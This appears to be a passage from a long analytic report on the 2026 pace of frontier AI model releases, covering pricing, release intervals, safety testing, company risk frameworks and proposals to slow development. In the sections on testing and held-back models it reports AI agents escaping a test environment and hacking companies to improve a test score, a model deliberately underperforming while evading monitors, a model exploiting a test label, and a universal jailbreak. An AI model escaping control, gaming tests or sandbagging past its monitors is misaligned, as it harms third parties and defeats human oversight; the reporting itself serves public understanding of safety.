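Google's three November launches completed a family that began with Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, so they probably followed one plan. Outsiders had expected Gemini 4 around the end of the year, according to 凤凰网, but the October launch does not show that Google hurried, because Google itself may not have planned a later date.

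The prices suggest competition more strongly than the release dates do. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic cut its prices to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, and eight days later OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. Competition should show up in prices first, because a company can change a price much faster than it can finish a model. However, OpenAI may have chosen its prices before Anthropic announced the cut.

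### How often developers release models

If competition keeps making developers hurry, the average time between their model releases should get shorter. It has done so over several years, but the trend for 2026 depends on which models people count.

In an article for Fast Company, Sullivan (2026) counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and 22 September. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days in the second. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. Sullivan adds that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed at either company.

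These averages are sensitive to which launches are counted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 105 days later, with Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in between. The average gap between these launches is 26 days, or 35 if Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, is left out. OpenAI's 51 days is the average of gaps of 77, 56 and 19 days. The 19-day gap is between GPT-6 Astra and its cheaper relatives, Sol and Luna, and without it the average is 67 days.

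Other counts give very different figures for about the same period:

- Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, includes intermediate versions but counts models launched together once. Anthropic's average gap was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35.
- SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out what it considers minor updates. It gives six releases by Anthropic and five by OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or one every 61 and 73 days.

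Both find that the two companies sped up over several years, so that conclusion does not depend much on the definition. SwiftAlerts did not find the same steady acceleration at Google, Meta or DeepSeek.

A stricter measure is the time between releases of a company's most capable general-purpose models. For Anthropic, these are Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and then Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. For OpenAI, they are GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra and 6.2 Astra.

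| Company | Days between successive top models, November 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 |
| OpenAI | 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 |

The waits between releases don't get steadily shorter in either row, and Anthropic's two most recent waits are its longest since April. Most of the extra launches in the second half of 2026 were cheaper or smaller models.

Industry-wide figures overstate how much individual developers have sped up. Segreto found that the average gap between launches by seven major developers fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in early 2026, but attributes much of the drop to more companies releasing models. Eight companies that each launch a model every 48 days together launch one every six days on average, even if none of them has sped up. 凤凰网 gets a similar figure, about one new flagship every six days, by adding at least 28 models from ten Chinese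 developers to the 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Segreto also points out that part of the change can happen only once, because developers used to save improvements for a big annual launch and now release them in smaller steps. Segreto thinks competition keeps the pace up because customers would leave a slower developer within a quarter, but gives no data on how quickly they leave.

### Other reasons to launch when they do

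AI's help with research could speed up development and lead to more launches, even without pressure from rivals. 凤凰网 cites an Anthropic report that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The rise is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

Yet Anthropic did not release its top models at shorter intervals during 2026. The faster research may therefore have led mainly to larger improvements per model and more models of other sizes. Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, doubts that AI's self-improvement explains the extra launches. In Sullivan's article, he attributes them to a better understanding of what customers want and to pressure from open models.

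Once a developer has trained a large model, it can use the same advances in several smaller, cheaper ones for different customers. OpenAI launched Sol and Luna 19 days after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. These launches are better evidence of how a company divides its market than of how fast its research is going.

Both companies want to sell shares to the public, and a new model may impress investors. On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially filed its first papers for a share listing, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and it launched Fable 5 eight days later. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut* reports that the company launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November and was aiming to list the following week.

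Anthropic launched a model in about a quarter of the weeks in this period, so a launch near any important date isn't surprising. Another explanation for Fable 5's timing is that the launch had to wait for the model's safeguards. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use, and says the safeguards pass some risky questions to a less capable model.

Chandrasekaran, of the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that developers time releases to keep their market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Rolfes, of the data company PitchBook, said that each company has to show investors a repeatable process rather than a single success. Both analysts gave informed opinions about the industry, but neither described a decision to move a particular launch.

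This motive is also hard to separate from rivalry, because the two companies compete for many of the same investors. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes OpenAI trying to win over Anthropic's frustrated customers before both companies' stock market listings.

Axios lists computing capacity among Anthropic's problems that spring. A developer that is short of chips might delay a popular new model because it could not serve everyone, or release a more efficient one sooner. Suppose that half of Anthropic's computing for customers went to Opus 5 and all of that work moved to Opus 5.5. If the 40% saving reflects computing costs, Anthropic could do the same work with 20% less customer computing. That would be a good reason to launch Opus 5.5 promptly, whatever OpenAI was doing, but there is no direct evidence that capacity determined the date.

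**Government action.** The best-documented delay in 2026 came from a government review rather than a rival. codingwithroby (2026), a newsletter for programmers, reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, under the White House's voluntary review, and to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July. Without that wait, the gap after GPT-5.5 would have been 64 days instead of 77. A US government order also forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

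### Customers who are tired of new models

Frequent releases create work for developers who build products on these models. 凤凰网 describes developers who spent late July adapting their software to Opus 5, then found two months later that Opus 5.5 rejected some of the same requests. Instructions that helped an older model can also make a newer one perform worse. For example, Opus 5 already checks its own work, so telling it to do so can make it check too much.

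Updating to a new model is often worth the trouble. In a demonstration by an Anthropic employee, handling a customer-service ticket cost 2.45 cents with Opus 4.8. Switching to Opus 5.5 with the old instructions lowered the cost to 2.02 cents, and rewriting the instructions lowered it to 1.83. More than a quarter of the saving came from rewriting the instructions, which customers have to do again for each new model. Customers also cannot ignore new versions, because developers retire the old ones. By late September, OpenAI had issued nine notices that year about retiring old models and features, and it was due to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT less than six months after launching it.

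Besides requiring developers to rewrite instructions, new model releases can make projects harder to plan. A software developer in Bengaluru told Mint that he could once plan with some confidence for a project that needed five engineers for six months, but after two model releases, one or two people might be enough. He now works in shorter cycles and tries not to get attached to any technical decision.

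Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that some companies are avoiding long commitments to one model so that they can switch as the lead changes. As in the launch-date game, a developer has less reason to rush if customers can easily leave whoever launched first. But it still has to stay close to the leader, because customers can leave an outdated model just as easily.

Many customers do not need the newest model. Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* finds that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, go to models that are not state of the art. The six models that handle most of the traffic offer about 77% of the best performance for 2.5% of Fable 5's price. But token share does not measure revenue, and the customers who pay most may care more about new releases. There is no sign yet that fatigue has made developers launch less often.

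### Launches and better hardware

None of these cases includes evidence that better chips or kernels let a developer launch a model sooner, so they do not show that the hardware feedback loop affected the timing of releases. Sullivan mentions that researchers use AI to design computing infrastructure, but does not connect this work to any launch date.

The closest statement to a claim that a model improved its hardware is OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models launched on 5 February, as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. The description refers to help with developing the model, which is software, and does not mention new chips.

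The known hardware gains would also be too small to detect from release dates. If a company spent an entire 70-day interval between top models on training, cutting training time by 1%, as AlphaEvolve did at Google, would bring the next launch forward by about 17 hours. Intervals in 2026 ranged from 12 to 84 days, and a government review added 13 days to one of them.

Even a larger gain in training speed might not lead to an earlier launch. Customers tested GPT-5.2 for several weeks after OpenAI had a working version, so a developer that finished training a week early could spend that week on more tests. To attribute a launch date to better hardware, we would need to know when training ended, how long it would have taken on the older hardware, and whether the developer released the model sooner as a result.

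## Safety testing, release rules and attempts to slow down

An earlier launch date leaves less time for safety tests. In 2024 OpenAI fitted a new set of tests for GPT-4o into a single week, and a member of the testing team later admitted that this was not the best approach. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back powerful models despite commercial pressure, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow the whole industry down. None of the main proposals for slowing it down targets chip design.

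### Which tests take time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, describes two kinds of test. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and compares the scores with levels set in advance. If its internal Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, OpenAI adds slower checks called deep dives. These can include attacks on the model by experts, laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outside organisations.

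A developer can write tests and book experts in advance, and it can run automated tests on unfinished versions of a model while training continues. The final checks are harder to do early because they cover the finished model together with the filters and monitors that will protect it. If testers find a weakness, the developer has to repair it and then test the repair. Suppose testing takes ten days, the repair five and retesting another five. If the developer has to launch after 15 days instead of 20, it can still find and repair the weakness, but it won't know whether the repair works.

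In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute also could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5 before release, though perhaps not for lack of time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this.

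Interpreting a test result can take longer than running the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes a test in which Astra had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the instructions did not say so. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they found that some unfinished versions of Astra had inferred that there was only one right answer from a label containing "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

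More testing time does not solve every problem. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. Faster chips would shorten automated tests but do little to speed up laboratory studies or expert reviews of transcripts.

### How much time testers have had

The best account of safety testing under time pressure is a Washington Post report from July 2024, which the Sun Journal also carried. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model to go through the company's new tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry.

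A representative of the testing team confirmed that the tests had taken one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was enough. The team had prepared for several weeks with dry runs and had human evaluators ready in different cities. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, and promised more time for testing in future.

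This is good evidence that a fixed date left less time for the tests, but weaker evidence about rivalry, because the report does not say why OpenAI's leaders chose that date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The version of the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published that month defends faster testing in general terms. It says that OpenAI can now release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that keep up, with periodic deep dives to check that they still measure the right things. This is reasonable up to a point, because a well-made automated test can be both quicker and more thorough than a panel of experts, but only for dangers that its designers thought of.

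Anthropic has had the opposite problem of testing too often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, says that the company used to require a comprehensive assessment every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. The current policy does not tie the most thorough risk reports to individual launches, so they can follow a slower schedule.

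Outside testers probably had more than a week to test Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. It released Astra 27 days later, so testers who started after the announcement had less than four weeks before the release. Two organisations, SecureBio and Irregular, tested Astra for biological and cybersecurity risks. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

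Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the safety report to clarify how some of the alignment tests related to Astra's training, and 19 days after it, OpenAI corrected health scores from a wrongly configured test. These corrections may show that OpenAI was in a hurry, or simply that it kept checking. The four weeks of testing also don't show that testing times in general have recovered since 2024, because OpenAI already suspected that Astra was unusually dangerous.

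### What the written rules say about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for the possibility that another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In that case OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
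- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it shortened the rule to "we may adjust our requirements". *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rule.

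The conditions are stricter than the short version suggests, but they have weaknesses. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so the first condition becomes easier to meet. The third requires OpenAI to be more careful than the least careful developer, but perhaps only slightly. If every other developer had the same rule, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in either of its August 2026 statements about Astra.

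Anthropic's rules changed more. The company had originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February and now argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

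The July 2026 version still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate Anthropic's research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Anthropic's July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has a clear lead | Usual safeguards | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead has gone |
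| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Usual safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | May weaken its own, under the conditions above | No promise to delay, but would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row matters most because a close and careless rival creates the most pressure to hurry, much as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Neither company promises to wait in that situation.

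Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the new policy abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would not make the world safer. That may be right, but the old promise was useful because it did not depend on Anthropic's opinion of its rivals. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

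Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced a third version of the framework that covers more kinds of risk. Google DeepMind updated this version in April 2026.

### Limits on AI that improves AI

OpenAI's framework treats AI self-improvement as one of three main dangers, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the framework's High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI must then improve its security. The Critical level means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be OpenAI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several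 months. At that level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Chip design counts under these rules only if it speeds up AI research. The system card for Astra includes one hardware test, in which the model writes kernels for OpenAI's own chips. OpenAI says Astra performed strongly but gives no score in the text. The other four tests cover research bugs, two kinds of model training and machine-learning competitions. Astra fixed about 32 of 41 real research bugs, below the level that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. None of the tests involves redesigning a circuit, although OpenAI's models have been doing this since early 2025.

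*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post, argues that the Critical threshold comes too late. Before the rule took effect, seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce almost three years of progress at that earlier pace. The post also notes that no outside organisation assessed GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, so OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold.

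Anthropic's threshold is lower but has milder consequences. It is met when progress is twice as fast as normal, AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was close to this, at 1.9 times the earlier pace and mostly because of AI, but saw no clear evidence in its index that the pace was still rising. If Anthropic crossed the threshold, it would have to log and analyse all its important AI development work, among other measures, but would not automatically have to pause.

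Better hardware alone would hardly move Anthropic towards that threshold. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. A one-off gain of 10% from better chips would add only about 4% to a normal year's progress.

### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Transformer describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as similarly capable at cyberattacks, but OpenAI released it to everyone, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic waited another 47 days before launching the Mythos-class Fable 5.

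Anthropic therefore did not immediately follow when a rival launched. Sam Altman called such warnings "fear-based marketing". A restricted release can be both cautious and good publicity, and Anthropic may also have needed the time to build the safeguards.

OpenAI's delay of Astra's release, reported by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), followed a serious accident. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical level for hacking.

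OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the research involving Astra. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused great cost and delay. Some training and tests involving Astra continued because they already met the new requirements.

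OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released Astra two days later. Under the normal safeguards for ordinary users, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% in a version for approved security organisations. OpenAI first offered that version to a limited group.

Continuous monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. If a developer monitored everything, a chip would have to do 20% more work at the same cost to offset the monitoring. By the earlier estimates, the AI models' circuit rewrites improved Jalapeño by about 4%, and at most 12%.

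These cases show that a developer can slow down while its rivals are close, but not that it would do so for long. OpenAI acted after its own agents had broken into other companies, and the pause on training for its next releases lasted two weeks. Anthropic launched no general model in August either, so the delay set OpenAI back less than it might have. After disclosing breaches of its own on 30 July, Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. This made another escape less likely, but also meant that Anthropic would learn less about what its models could do.

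A US government review delayed the general release of GPT-5.6, and DW reports that the White House order suspending Anthropic's Fable in June also covered Mythos.

### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The programmer Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 people had signed by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

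The letter asked for a way to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. That request addresses the main difficulty in the launch-date game, because a promise to wait is worth more if rivals can check it. OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace.

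In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves too slowly, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. In September he called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

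The waiting period would slow software improvement much more than chip development. If a round of software improvement takes about three months, as in Forethought's estimate for training a new model, waiting 60 to 90 days would make each round 1.7 to 2 times as long. The same wait would lengthen the 34-month chip cycle used earlier by only 6 to 9%.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer's newsletter, compares three proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

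Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At its average pace over the past year, Anthropic would release about nine more top models in that time.

### Cartels, regulatory capture and China

A joint slowdown can look like a cartel. The Associated Press reported that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace. The worry about collusion has a sound economic basis, because in the launch-date game Larch and Rowan each earn more if both wait, but customers get the new models later. A court cannot easily tell from the delay alone whether two firms delayed to protect the public or to increase their profits.

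Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

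But a law may lead to accusations that large companies are writing rules to keep out small ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Big developers can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than start-ups can. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, which would answer part of the objection but would not help a new company trying to build a model as powerful as Anthropic's.

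The objection about China is harder to answer. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and all of a lead of that size if it delayed American models by the full wait and Chinese developers did not wait. Amodei himself warns of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States.

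The letter's answer is to make the effort international, though it does not explain how to persuade China to join. The policy researcher Helen Toner told a Senate hearing that the United States should stay ahead, but not if that means losing control of AI altogether. Her argument gives both countries a reason to slow down if they believe the danger is real, but they would still need some way to check on each other.

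### How the proposals would affect chip design

A limit on how fast capabilities grow would cover gains from any source, whether a new training method or Larch training on more efficient chips. Approval before release would also cover all of these gains, since the regulator would judge the finished model.

Rules about AI that helps to build AI are less clear. Representative Greg Casar wants the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Depending on the definition, the ban might cover a model that redesigns a multiplier for an AI chip, or only one that trains its successor. Amodei's waiting period is unclear in the same way. If it covered only direct work on the next model, a developer could use its newest model to work on chips and kernels from the first day.

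A rule for individual AI developers would also leave out much of the chip industry, including AMD and the future customers of GPT-Synopsys. Regulators would at least have months to notice a new chip while a factory made it, but they would have no such warning of a faster kernel.
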